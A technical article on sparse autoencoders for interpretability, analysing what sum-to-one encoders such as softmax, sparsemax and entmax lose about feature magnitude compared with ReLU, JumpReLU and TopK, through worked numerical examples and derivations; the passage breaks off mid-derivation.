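# What is lost when interpretability dictionaries force feature activations to sum to one

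## Feature dictionaries and encoders whose outputs sum to one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, such as a language or image model, to break that activity into parts that a person can name. Each layer of the larger network represents the current input as a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. A single number in that list is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model the paper starts from, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover, from the activation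 vector alone, the few directions that went into the sum and how much of each.

Encoders differ in the values they allow feature activations to take. Most allow any non-negative value, but a smaller family forces the activations for each input to sum to one, so that they behave like percentages. This rule has engineering advantages, but percentages leave out the size of the whole. A dough that is 60% flour could be enough for one roll or for a bakery's daily batch. Researchers often want to know how strongly a concept is present, as well as which concepts are present, so the rule may discard information they want. How much is lost depends partly on the mathematics and partly on whether trained networks use magnitude.

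### From activation vector to code and back

The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes one score for each feature. In the standard design the score is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. A nonlinearity σ then turns the scores into the code, a list of feature activations in which most entries are zero. The decoder holds the dictionary, which has one vector (an atom) per feature. It multiplies each atom by the activation of its feature and adds up the results, along with a constant vector, to get an approximation of x. In symbols:

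z = Ex + b (scores), f = σ(z) (code), x̂ = Df + c (reconstruction)

The columns of D are the atoms, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the code f as the linear weights that combine them. D has many more atoms than x has entries. For example, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 49,152 atoms for an image model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Training keeps the larger network fixed and adjusts only E, b, D and c, so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active on any one input.

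This procedure does not guarantee that a coordinate of the code matches a concept. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 language models, calls the learned coordinates "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features the model is supposed to contain. Many other papers use "feature" for both.

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. Earlier work on language models found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) note in *Projecting Assumptions*. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions this method alongside a second one, intervention. A researcher adds a multiple of the feature's atom to the network's activations, or removes the feature's contribution, and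 observes how the output changes. Using such an edit to change behavior on purpose is called steering. Interventions support a stronger claim than descriptions do because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature can fit a verbal description without the network using it.

Both methods depend on the size of the activation. Ranking inputs by a feature's activation makes sense only if a higher number means more of the concept, and steering requires choosing how large a multiple of the atom to add. People now rely on such readings in applied work too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite their use in debugging deployed networks and in finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

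### Encoders without a fixed total

Suppose a dictionary has only three features, and on some input their scores are 2, 1.5 and 0.5.

ReLU, the oldest choice, keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. Here it returns (2, 1.5, 0.5), so the reconstruction is twice the first atom, plus one and a half times the second, plus half the third. JumpReLU gives each feature a positive threshold, leaves scores above it unchanged, and sets scores below it to zero. With all thresholds at 1.2, the code is (2, 1.5, 0). TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which for k = 2 also gives (2, 1.5, 0). Some implementations, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), apply ReLU before TopK to remove negative scores.

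ReLU alone does not make a code sparse enough, so early dictionaries added an L1 penalty to the training objective. For a non-negative code, this penalizes the sum of the activations. Because the penalty applies to large, correct activations as well as small, stray ones, training can always lower the loss slightly by setting every activation below the value that gives the best reconstruction, an effect called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, cite unwanted side effects of the L1 penalty as one reason for their new design. JumpReLU dictionaries penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. TopK needs no penalty, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, chose it to control sparsity directly. However,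 researchers must still choose k, and the same k applies to every input.

### Softmax, sparsemax and entmax

A sum-to-one encoder ends in a function whose output always lies on the simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that total one. With three features, the simplex is a flat triangle whose corners are the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Softmax is the most familiar function of this kind. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

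softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the scores (2, 1.5, 0.5), the exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, and dividing by their sum gives (0.547, 0.331, 0.122). An exponential is never zero, so every feature gets some weight on every input, which is a serious drawback in a dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms.

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that can return exact zeros. Sparsemax treats the list of scores as a point in space and returns the point of the simplex nearest to it. The nearest point often lies on an edge or a corner, where some coordinates vanish. The answer has a simple form:

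sparsemax(z)ᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

A feature whose score exceeds the threshold τ gets the excess, and every other feature gets zero. Unlike the thresholds of JumpReLU, which training fixes once, τ depends on all the scores for the current input. The supplement to *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* derives it with a Lagrange multiplier. Minimizing the squared distance under the condition that the entries total one forces every active entry to equal its score minus the same number τ. If k features are active, adding up those k equations and setting the sum to one gives

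τ = (sum of the k highest scores − 1) / k

and the right k is the largest for which the k-th highest score still exceeds the τ computed from the top k. In the example, k = 1 gives τ = 1, which the top score of 2 exceeds. With k = 2, τ is (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25, and the second score, 1.5, is still above it. With k = 3, τ is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, and 0.5 falls short. So two features are active, τ is 1.25, and the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

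Between softmax and sparsemax lies a whole family. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced α-entmax for machine translation and for a word-inflection task. They started from the observation that softmax and sparsemax solve nearly the same problem. Each picks the point p on the simplex that maximizes the weighted average of the scores plus a bonus for spreading the weight out, and they differ only in the formula for the bonus: softmax uses the Shannon entropy, sparsemax the Gini entropy. A parameter α moves smoothly from one bonus to the other. At α = 1 the result is softmax and at α = 2 it is sparsemax. For any α above 1 there is again a threshold:

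α-entmax(z)ᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0), raised to the power 1/(α − 1)

with τ chosen so that the entries total one. For α = 1.5 this means halving the scores, subtracting τ and squaring what remains. The halved scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.25, the threshold works out at about 0.181, and the squares are (0.671, 0.324, 0.005). The third feature survives, barely. Larger values of α generally give sparser outputs, as *EntmaxKV* (2026) notes in its account of the family.

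The example shows what each function does with the size of the scores when all of them shift or scale together.

| Nonlinearity | Scores (2, 1.5, 0.5) | Add 1 to every score | Double every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | (3, 2.5, 1.5) | (4, 3, 1) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.2 | (2, 1.5, 0) | (3, 2.5, 1.5) | (4, 3, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 1.5, 0) | (3, 2.5, 0) | (4, 3, 0) |
| Softmax | (0.547, 0.331, 0.122) | (0.547, 0.331, 0.122) | (0.705, 0.259, 0.035) |
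| 1.5-entmax | (0.671, 0.324, 0.005) | (0.671, 0.324, 0.005) | (0.831, 0.169, 0) |
| Sparsemax | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the outputs in the bottom three rows, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Martins and Astudillo prove this for softmax and sparsemax. For entmax, it follows from the formula, because τ shifts to cancel the added amount.

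With ReLU, doubling the scores doubles every activation, and the reconstruction (apart from the constant vector) doubles too. With the sum-to-one functions, the total stays at one and weight shifts toward the feature with the highest score. Sparsemax gives that feature all the weight once its score is at least 1 above the runner-up's. In the example, doubling raises the lead from 0.5 to 1, so the second feature's activation drops to zero even though its score rises from 1.5 to 3. For α-entmax the required lead is 1/(α − 1), which is 2 for 1.5-entmax, while softmax never gives one feature all the weight.

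### Two ways of computing the scores

The same nonlinearity can sit on top of quite different scores. The standard choice is an inner product: multiply the entries of x by the entries of a vector belonging to the feature and add them up. Wang and colleagues use a version that they borrow from the attention mechanism of transformers, in which one learned matrix turns the input into a "query", another turns each dictionary vector into a "key", and the score is the inner product of the two, divided by the square root of their length in entries. Hindupur and colleagues instead give each feature a prototype wᵢ, a point in the same space as the activation vectors, and score by negative squared distance:

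zᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

The highest possible score is zero, when x lies exactly on the prototype. The constant λ multiplies all the scores, so a larger λ makes sparsemax favor the nearest prototypes more strongly.

Stretching the input can have opposite effects on the two kinds of score. If a feature's vector is (1, 0) and the input grows from (1, 0) to (3, 0), the inner product rises from 1 to 3. The negative squared distance, with λ = 1, falls from 0 to −4 because the input has moved past the prototype. Hindupur and colleagues want this behavior because, in their view, a linear score mainly emphasizes direction, while a distance lets the encoder distinguish concepts that point the same way but differ in size. The feature's final activation also depends on how all the other scores change.

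### Input norm, intensity and share

Arguments about whether these encoders "lose magnitude" are easy to muddle, because the word can refer to three different quantities.

The input norm is the length of the activation vector x. It describes the input as a whole and doesn't depend on the dictionary. Intensity is how strongly one concept is present, regardless of what else is present. Share is the fraction of the total that a sum-to-one code assigns to one feature.

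A hypothetical network represents only anger and French, along two perpendicular unit-length directions. One message has an intensity of 1 on each, a second has 3 on each, and a third has 3 for anger and 1 for French. For simplicity, each feature's share is its intensity divided by the sum of both.

| Message | Anger, French (intensity) | Input norm | Share of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
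| Second | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 0.50 |
| Third | 3, 1 | 3.16 | 0.75 |

Anger triples from the first message to the second, but its share stays the same. From the second to the third, anger doesn't change, but its share rises by half because there is less French. The input norm tracks neither anger nor its share, since it falls from the second message to the third.

Softmax, sparsemax and 1.5-entmax do not compute plain proportions. If anger scores 3 and another concept scores 1, anger's plain proportion is 0.75, but softmax assigns it 0.88, and sparsemax and 1.5-entmax both assign it 1. A share of 0.75 in a sparsemax code therefore does not mean that the concept makes up three quarters of anything measurable in the network. ReLU activations also measure intensity imperfectly, because of shrinkage, but they can rise when the intensity does.

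### Where the idea came from and why designers want it

Dictionaries whose activations have a fixed sum are older than sparsemax. *Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices* (2014) expressed each data point as a weighted average of learned points, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and used the non-zero weights to identify which learned points contributed. Sparsemax was introduced two years later for attention and multi-label classification. It seems to have been first used as an encoder for interpretable features in a study of sentence representations.

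Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, trained one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a vector and a second to reconstruct the sentence. A layer between them made the vector sparse. One version of the layer kept the k largest entries, as TopK does. Another applied sparsemax, which they chose because it lets the number of non-zero entries vary from sentence to sentence. They trained on film dialogue and on image captions, with more than half a million sentences of each.

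The interpretability score is the average similarity between all pairs of the ten sentences with the highest value in each dimension of the code. Scores closer to zero mean more similar sentences. On the captions, random pairs scored −3.12, an ordinary dense autoencoder −3.00, and the top-k version with k = 15 −2.86. The sparsemax versions scored between −3.25 and −3.29, worse than random pairs. On film dialogue, the sparsemax versions scored between −2.01 and −2.13, compared with −2.06 for random pairs and −1.76 for top-k.

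Trifonov and colleagues' explanation is that, because the entries of a sparsemax code sum to one, a high value can reflect "a lack of other features" as well as a strong presence of the feature itself. A caption with few other features can therefore outrank a caption full of the concept. They add that sparsemax is better at detecting whether a feature is present at all, and one result on the dialogue data is consistent with this. When they drew ten sentences at random from all those with a non-zero value, instead of taking the top ten, a sparsemax version had the best score of any model, −1.89.

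The evidence for this explanation is thin. On the captions, the sparsemax versions also did worst on the random draws, so the ranking of sentences cannot fully explain their poor results there. Trifonov and colleagues also mention the varying number of active entries as a possible cause, but they ran no experiment to separate its effect from that of the fixed total. Their decoder was a recurrent network rather than a weighted sum of atoms, so the result applies to modern dictionaries only by analogy. The paper is still an early and clear statement of the concern that a feature's share of the total can be mistaken for its intensity.

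Later designers adopted sparsemax for other reasons, one being that it avoids the usual shrinkage. The L1 penalty on a non-negative code equals the sum of its entries, so if that sum is always one, the penalty is constant and does not push activations down. Wang and colleagues train their Sparsemax SAE on reconstruction error alone. SpaDE, the distance-based encoder of Hindupur and colleagues, keeps a penalty that weights each activation by the squared distance from the input to its prototype. This penalty can draw active prototypes toward the data and shift weight between features, but it cannot lower the total.

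The other attraction, which Trifonov and colleagues had in mind, is that the number of active features adjusts to the input. If the three scores are nearly level, say (2, 1.9, 1.8), sparsemax activates all three features, with weights of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. If one score stands out, as in (2, 0.5, 0.5), it activates only that feature. TopK with k = 2 would activate two features in both cases. Wang and colleagues see the benefit as mainly practical, since nobody has a good rule for choosing k in advance. Hindupur and colleagues argue from geometry that some concepts occupy a single direction in a network's activations and others need several (the days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions), so an encoder that always activates the same number of features will suit some concepts and fail others.

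As of December 2026, no published feature dictionary appears to use an entmax or plain softmax encoder. Wang and colleagues mention entmax only as a form of attention, and their ablations replace sparsemax with ReLU but not softmax. The absence of softmax is easy to understand because it leaves no feature at zero. The absence of entmax is more puzzling, since it produces exact zeros, its number of active features also varies with the input, and Peters and colleagues published a fast exact algorithm for α = 1.5 in 2019.

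## What the mathematics allows a sum-to-one code to say about size

With a sum-to-one code, the decoder outputs a weighted average of the atoms. The possible averages of two atoms fill the line segment between them, and those of three atoms fill a triangle. In general, they fill the atoms' convex hull, the smallest region that contains every atom and the line segment between any two of its points. Every reconstruction lies in this region, whichever sum-to-one encoder produced the code.

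Adding a constant vector c does not enlarge the region. Because the weights total one, the constant can move inside the average:

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c = Σ fᵢ(dᵢ + c)

It shifts all the atoms by the same amount, and the hull moves with them. Without a constant, the triangle inequality also limits the length of the reconstruction:

‖x̂‖ ≤ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ length of the longest atom

The reconstruction formula in Wang and colleagues' Sparsemax SAE has no constant term, so this limit applies to it directly. If its longest atom had length 20, an input of length 50 would leave an error of at least 30, whatever activations the encoder produced. A ReLU dictionary doesn't have this limit because its activations can grow.

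A sum-to-one code can also impose a minimum length on reconstructions. With two perpendicular atoms at (10, 0) and (0, 10), the shortest weighted average is (5, 5), whose length is 7.07. This is also the best available reconstruction of the input (1, 1), which points in the same direction but has a length of 1.41. The minimum length is zero if the atoms' hull contains the origin.

A sum-to-one dictionary doesn't necessarily lose size, because training can make its atoms longer and any finite dataset fits inside the hull of some set of atoms. But the dictionary has to represent size in some way other than a larger total activation.

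### Three points on a line

A one-dimensional example shows what information about size a sum-to-one code keeps and loses. The inputs are single numbers, and the points 1, 2 and 3 are both the encoder's prototypes and the decoder's atoms. The encoder applies sparsemax to the negative squared distances between the input and the prototypes, as SpaDE does, with λ = 1.

| Input | Scores | Code | Reconstruction |
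|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −4, −9) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2.2 | (−1.44, −0.04, −0.64) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 2.2 |
| 5 | (−16, −9, −4) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| 10 | (−81, −64, −49) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |

For the input 2.2, the sparsemax threshold is (−0.04 − 0.64 − 1)/2 = −0.84. Subtracting it from the top two scores leaves 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The reconstruction is exact for every input from 1 to 3, but only because λ suits the spacing of the points. For the input 2.2, λ = 2 gives the code (0, 1, 0) and a reconstruction of 2, while λ = 0.5 gives the code (0, 0.65, 0.35) and a reconstruction of 2.35. Hindupur and colleagues train λ along with the other parameters.

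For inputs above 3, the decoder's output stays at the edge of the hull. A better decoder wouldn't separate 5 from 10, because the encoder gives them the same code. Softmax would put about 0.993 on the third atom for the input 5 and 0.9999997 for the input 10, but this difference is of little practical use.

Multiplying out the squared distance explains why the code stops changing:

−λ‖x − wᵢ‖² = −λ‖x‖² + 2λwᵢ·x − λ‖wᵢ‖²

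The first term is the same for every feature, and sparsemax ignores any amount common to all the scores, so the squared length of the input drops out. Each feature's score is left with a constant and an inner product between the input and the feature's prototype. Hindupur and colleagues use this to prove that SpaDE is a piecewise linear function of its input, despite the squares in its formula. The inner products still depend on the input's size. As an input moves outward in a fixed direction, the gap between any two scores changes at a constant rate. Unless two prototypes tie, the one that extends furthest in that direction eventually leads every other score by 1 and takes all the weight. In the example, the third score exceeds the second by 2x − 5, which reaches 1 at x = 3.

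### Where size goes inside the hull

Between 1 and 3, the code preserves size completely by changing which atoms are active. Suppose the line represents anger. The dictionary then has separate atoms for weak, medium and strong anger, and no single feature measures anger as a whole. The middle feature's activation is 1 at an intensity of 2, 0.8 at 2.2 and 0 at 3, so it falls as anger rises above 2. A researcher who ranked messages by that feature would find moderately angry ones at the top and the angriest at the bottom.

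Hindupur and colleagues argue that a concept can reasonably be represented as a location in activation space, meaning a vector with a magnitude as well as a direction. They cite a theorem by Arora and colleagues (2018) showing that, under a simple model of how text arises, word embeddings are convex combinations of concept vectors. If networks do store concepts as locations, a dictionary of locations loses nothing by giving weak anger and strong anger separate entries.

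There is a little evidence that dictionaries do this when their activations are capped. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, describes dictionaries for GPT-2 that use a function to keep each activation below 1 but let atoms have any length. Some pairs of learned atoms pointed in almost the same direction, which did not happen in the ordinary dictionaries used for comparison. The post's hypothesis is that the dictionary needed the same direction at several lengths. The new dictionaries also had slightly higher reconstruction errors, perhaps because a fixed number of atoms had to store all the information about length. Neither explanation was tested directly, and capping each activation is a weaker constraint than fixing their sum.

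Size can also affect how concentrated the code is. In the Sparsemax SAE, stretching the input multiplies every score by the same factor. *SparseMAP* (2018), which extends sparsemax to structured prediction, notes that larger scores make the result more likely to land on the boundary of the simplex, where some activations are zero. With the scores (2, 1.5, 0.5) from the earlier example, sparsemax gives:

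- (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) at a tenth of the size
- (0.5, 0.375, 0.125) at a quarter
- (0.75, 0.25, 0) at full size
- (1, 0, 0) at double the size and beyond

Anyone who knew the input's direction could read its length from this sequence until the code reached the corner. Without the direction, the code is ambiguous, since the smaller scores (1, 0.5, 0) also give (0.75, 0.25, 0). The decoder can use the code's concentration to vary the reconstruction's length to some extent, because averaging atoms that point in different directions shortens the result. An equal average of k perpendicular atoms of length L has length L/√k, so spreading the weight from one atom to 100 makes the reconstruction ten times shorter. Spreading the weight also changes the reconstruction's direction, so the decoder cannot use this method to change length alone.

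### Storing the norm separately

A designer can instead remove size from the code by dividing the input by its norm, encoding and decoding the result, and multiplying the reconstruction by that norm. In the one-dimensional example, 5 and 10 both become 1, which the dictionary reconstructs exactly. Multiplying by the respective norms, 5 and 10, then recovers the inputs.

Work on another kind of dictionary suggests why this step matters. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained dictionaries on the language model Qwen3-8B with a score that multiplies the cosine between the input and the feature's vector by the input norm raised to a power a. At a = 1 this is an inner product (up to a common scale), and at a = 0 it ignores the norm. When they learned a single value of a for all features, it settled near 0.26. When they fixed a at 0, training collapsed. They explain that the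 decoder still had to reproduce the input at full scale, and only the sparse code could supply the magnitude. An encoder that looks only at direction gives the same code to an input and to a copy three times as long, so the decoder needs another source for the length. One of the design variants they ablate restores the norm after decoding.

Restoring the norm creates a small problem for a sum-to-one dictionary. Dividing each input by its norm gives it length 1, but the average of two perpendicular atoms of length 1 has length 0.71, so multiplying by the norm would give a reconstruction 29% too short. Longer atoms fix this, as does rescaling the average to length 1 before multiplying.

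A bigger limitation is that the input norm is not the intensity of any one concept. In the earlier example of three messages about anger and French, anger had intensities of 1, 3 and 3 and shares of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. Multiplying each share by the input norm gives 0.71, 2.12 and 2.37. This restores the tripling of anger from the first message to the second, but gives the third a higher value than the second even though their anger is the same. Multiplying the shares by the sum of the intensities (2, 6 and 4) gives the correct values of 1, 3 and 3. Recovering intensity therefore requires storing the total of the activations, which a sum-to-one encoder never computes. Even then, the method works only if the shares are plain proportions, which sparsemax does not return.

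### The zero-atom theorem

Hindupur and colleagues have a better defense of the simplex that doesn't require a second number for each input. SpaDE's training objective comes from *K-Deep Simplex* (2020), which represents each data point by weights on the simplex and learns the atoms those weights combine. In an appendix, they prove that this framework can express anything ordinary sparse coding can, provided one rescales the data and adds an atom.

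The proof is short. Suppose an ordinary dictionary represents each input as x = Df, where the code f is non-negative and its total varies from input to input. Let M be the largest total in the dataset. Dividing by M gives

x/M = D(f/M)

The entries of f/M are non-negative and total at most one. We can add an all-zero atom and give it the remaining weight, which makes the new code total one without changing the reconstruction. Any error in the original representation is also divided by M.

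The theorem places no constraint on the original code, but its proof works only if the code is non-negative. This gap is minor, because one can replace a negative activation with a positive activation on an atom pointing the opposite way.

Suppose the largest total activation in a dataset is 100 and the typical total is 5. A typical input with activations of 3 and 2 gets the code (0.03, 0.02, 0.95), where the last entry belongs to the zero atom. Doubling both activations gives (0.06, 0.04, 0.90), and doubling only the first gives (0.06, 0.02, 0.92). Multiplying the first two entries by 100 recovers the activations each time. These entries are the activations in different units, because the zero atom's entry changes to keep the sum at one.

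This is consistent with the limit on length. Dividing the data by 100 has the same effect as making the atoms 100 times longer, and the hull of those longer atoms and the origin contains every input in the dataset. So a non-negative code that sums to one can, in principle, represent how strongly each concept is present.

The construction would be easy to apply if one hypothesis about vision models were true. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) starts from the fact that a single attention head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, with weights that sum to one. A layer with several heads adds their outputs, so the result is a sum of averages. The paper proposes that activations are built this way more generally, with a few concept regions active at once and each contributing a convex combination of its own atoms. The weights would then sum to the number of active regions. If an input had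 three active regions and no input had more than five, the zero atom would need a weight of only 0.4.

### From a possible code to a trained one

The theorem guarantees that a suitable code exists, but a sparsemax encoder may not be able to compute it, and training may not find it.

Sparsemax can output any point on the simplex, because it leaves a point already on the simplex unchanged. To get (0.03, 0.02, 0.95), the encoder can use those numbers as its scores. But the zero atom's score then has to equal one minus the sum of the active features' scores, and different inputs activate different features. Both kinds of encoder compute scores that are linear in the input (for SpaDE, after removing the part that all the scores share), so one fixed formula cannot give the right score for every set of active features. If the zero atom's score stays at 1, which is correct when no feature is present,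 the scores are (0.03, 0.02, 1). Sparsemax subtracts a threshold of about 0.017 from each, giving a code of roughly (0.013, 0.003, 0.983). In the original units, the activations fall from 3 and 2 to about 1.3 and 0.3. Training might compensate by changing the other scores, or it might reach a different solution.

SpaDE's distance-weighted penalty favors a different solution. Hindupur and colleagues start training with prototypes and atoms in the same places. In the worked case, suppose the two features have perpendicular atoms. In the original units, the input is (3, 2), and the atoms that the theorem requires are at (100, 0), (0, 100) and (0, 0). If each prototype sits on its atom, the penalty is

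0.03 × 9,413 + 0.02 × 9,613 + 0.95 × 13 ≈ 487

Atoms at (6, 0) and (0, 4), each with an activation of 0.5, would reconstruct the same input exactly, with a penalty of 13. The penalty therefore favors atoms near the data, whose activations are shares rather than rescaled intensities. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty's weight, which Hindupur and colleagues set as low as one millionth in some experiments. Prototypes can also move away from atoms during training. The Sparsemax SAE has no such penalty, but its objective doesn't favor the theorem's solution either.

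Neither design reserves an atom at zero. Training could shrink one to zero, or it could split the unused weight between two opposite atoms so that their contributions cancel. In the worked case, opposite atoms with weights of 0.475 each could replace the zero atom. The reconstruction would be correct, but the code would appear to contain two strong features that together have no effect on the reconstruction.

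The theorem also depends on M, the largest total in the dataset. If M is 100 and a new input has activations of 90 and 60, which sum to 150, the zero atom would need a weight of −0.5. With perpendicular atoms, the nearest point in the hull is (65, 35). This reconstruction is too short, and it changes the ratio between the two features from 1.5 to nearly 1.9. A larger M leaves room for such inputs but makes every other input's shares smaller.

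A large M could be a considerable problem for language models, because a few inputs are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which unusually large values appear at a few positions in the text and in a few entries of the activation vector. In the middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. If such outliers set M, the shares of ordinary features become tiny, and small errors in the scores matter more. In the worked case, an error of 0.01 in the first feature's score is a third of its intended activation.

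To keep outliers from dominating a dictionary, Delisle and Tan also tried subtracting the component along the main direction before encoding and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where that direction held 99.9% of the variance, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. A sum-to-one dictionary might gain more from this treatment because, unlike the TopK dictionaries they used, it can't raise its total activation to fit an outlier. There seems to be no experiment on this.

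### Fixing the length of the atoms

Most ordinary dictionaries require every atom to have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce an L1 penalty by making the atoms longer and the activations smaller, without changing the reconstruction. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies an ordinary ReLU dictionary to networks that solve physics equations, points out that the rule puts all the information about scale in the code, so a larger activation always means that more of the atom's direction is present.

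In a sum-to-one dictionary the L1 penalty is constant, so lengthening the atoms cannot reduce it. If the atoms were fixed at unit length and there were no constant vector, no reconstruction could be longer than 1, and any mixture of different atoms would be shorter. The dictionary could no longer place atoms for weak, medium and strong anger along the same direction, because only one point in each direction has length 1. The inputs would have to be scaled down to fit, and the dictionary would need a zero atom or some other way to shorten the reconstruction. The theorem's construction does start from unit-length atoms and shrink the data.

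If the atoms can vary in length, as in *K-Deep Simplex*, the dictionary can fit larger inputs, but activations are harder to compare across features. A share of 0.1 on an atom of length 50 adds a vector of length 5 to the reconstruction, which is five times as long as the vector added by a share of 0.5 on an atom of length 2. Before ranking the features of one input by importance, a researcher needs to multiply each share by the length of its atom to get the size of the feature's contribution.

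## How a fixed total makes features compete

When activations must total one, a feature can gain weight only if other features lose the same amount. The encoder's derivatives show which features lose it. Martins and Astudillo work them out for softmax and sparsemax. If f is the code, a small rise in score j changes activation i at the rate

softmax: ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ = fᵢ(δᵢⱼ − fⱼ)

sparsemax: ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ = δᵢⱼ − 1/|S| if i and j are both in the support S, and 0 otherwise

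where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and |S| is the number of active features. The sparsemax formula comes from the threshold τ. Raising one active score raises τ by 1/|S| of that amount, and sparsemax subtracts τ from every active score.

The derivatives of the activations with respect to any one score add up to zero, so when raising a score increases one feature's activation, the others decrease by the same total. The functions differ in how they divide this decrease. With softmax, each of the other activations falls in proportion to its size. With sparsemax, all the other active features fall by the same amount, regardless of size. 1.5-entmax is in between, with decreases proportional to the square root of the activation.

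Under sparsemax, the effect of raising an active feature's score also depends on how many features are active. If 20 are active, raising one score by 0.1 adds 0.095 to that feature's weight and subtracts 0.005 from each of the other 19. If two are active, the same increase adds 0.05 to one and subtracts 0.05 from the other. If only one is active, it already has all the weight, so nothing changes.

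In the worked example with scores (2, 1.5, 0.5), raising the second score to 2 moves the sparsemax code from (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the first feature stands for anger and the second for French, the message now contains more French and the same amount of anger, but the anger feature's activation has fallen by a third.

### Competition in other encoders

The table shows how each encoder's code changes, starting from the same three scores, when a single score rises.

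| Encoder | Second score rises from 1.5 to 2 | Third score rises from 0.5 to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, +0.5, 0) | (0, 0, +1.1) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 1.2 | (0, +0.5, 0) | (0, 0, +1.6) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0, +0.5, 0) | (0, −1.5, +1.6) |
| Softmax | (−0.097, +0.118, −0.022) | (−0.107, −0.065, +0.172) |
| 1.5-entmax | (−0.171, +0.176, −0.005) | (−0.157, −0.106, +0.263) |
| Sparsemax | (−0.25, +0.25, 0) | (−0.117, −0.117, +0.233) |

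ReLU and JumpReLU treat each feature separately. TopK makes features compete for places. When the third score overtakes the second, the second feature drops out, but the first keeps its full activation of 2. The sum-to-one encoders also make features compete for activation size.

Classical sparse coding produces a different kind of competition. Instead of computing the code in one pass, it searches for the non-negative code that minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. With unit-length atoms and a penalty of weight μ on the sum of the activations (added to half the squared error), each active feature in the solution satisfies

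fᵢ = dᵢ·x − μ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)fⱼ

A feature's activation falls when another active atom points in a similar direction, because that atom already accounts for part of the input. Perpendicular atoms have an inner product of zero and do not affect each other.

Suppose the atom for "dog" is (1, 0), the atom for "wolf" is (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0). A ReLU encoder that used the atoms as its weights would return 1 for dog and 0.8 for wolf, and the reconstruction, (1.64, 0.48), would be far too long. Sparse coding, ignoring the small penalty, returns 1 for dog and 0 for wolf. This competition is useful because it prevents two features from both representing the same part of the input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which studies a dictionary that selects its atoms one after another, notes that closely aligned atoms are acceptable as long as they don't activate on the same input.

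Given the scores 1 and 0.8, sparsemax returns (0.6, 0.4) whether the two atoms overlap or are perpendicular. The fixed total therefore makes features compete even when their atoms are perpendicular, and in that case the competition is purely an artifact of the total. Training can adjust the scores so that overlapping features suppress each other where they should, but the encoder would still take weight from unrelated features.

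Hindupur and colleagues also want competition because it lets the regions where features are active take more varied shapes. A single ReLU feature with a linear score is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. In an encoder with a fixed total, the boundary of each feature's region depends on the other features' scores as well. In the earlier example with prototypes at 1, 2 and 3, the middle feature is active only between 1 and 3, which a single ReLU feature cannot reproduce. This is an advantage for concepts that occupy a bounded region or exclude each other.

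That argument concerns which features are active. TopK makes features compete to be active without shrinking the ones it keeps, whereas sparsemax uses a single threshold both to remove weak features and to reduce strong ones.

When one feature's score rises, a zero atom would keep the other features' activations unchanged only if its own score fell by the same amount. Because the encoder's scores are linear, it cannot guarantee this for every set of active features.

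### Negative correlations between unrelated concepts

Competition also affects statistics computed over a dataset. Since the activations total one on every input, the total never varies, and its covariance with any activation is zero. Separating out the covariance of feature i with itself gives

Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) = −Var(fᵢ)

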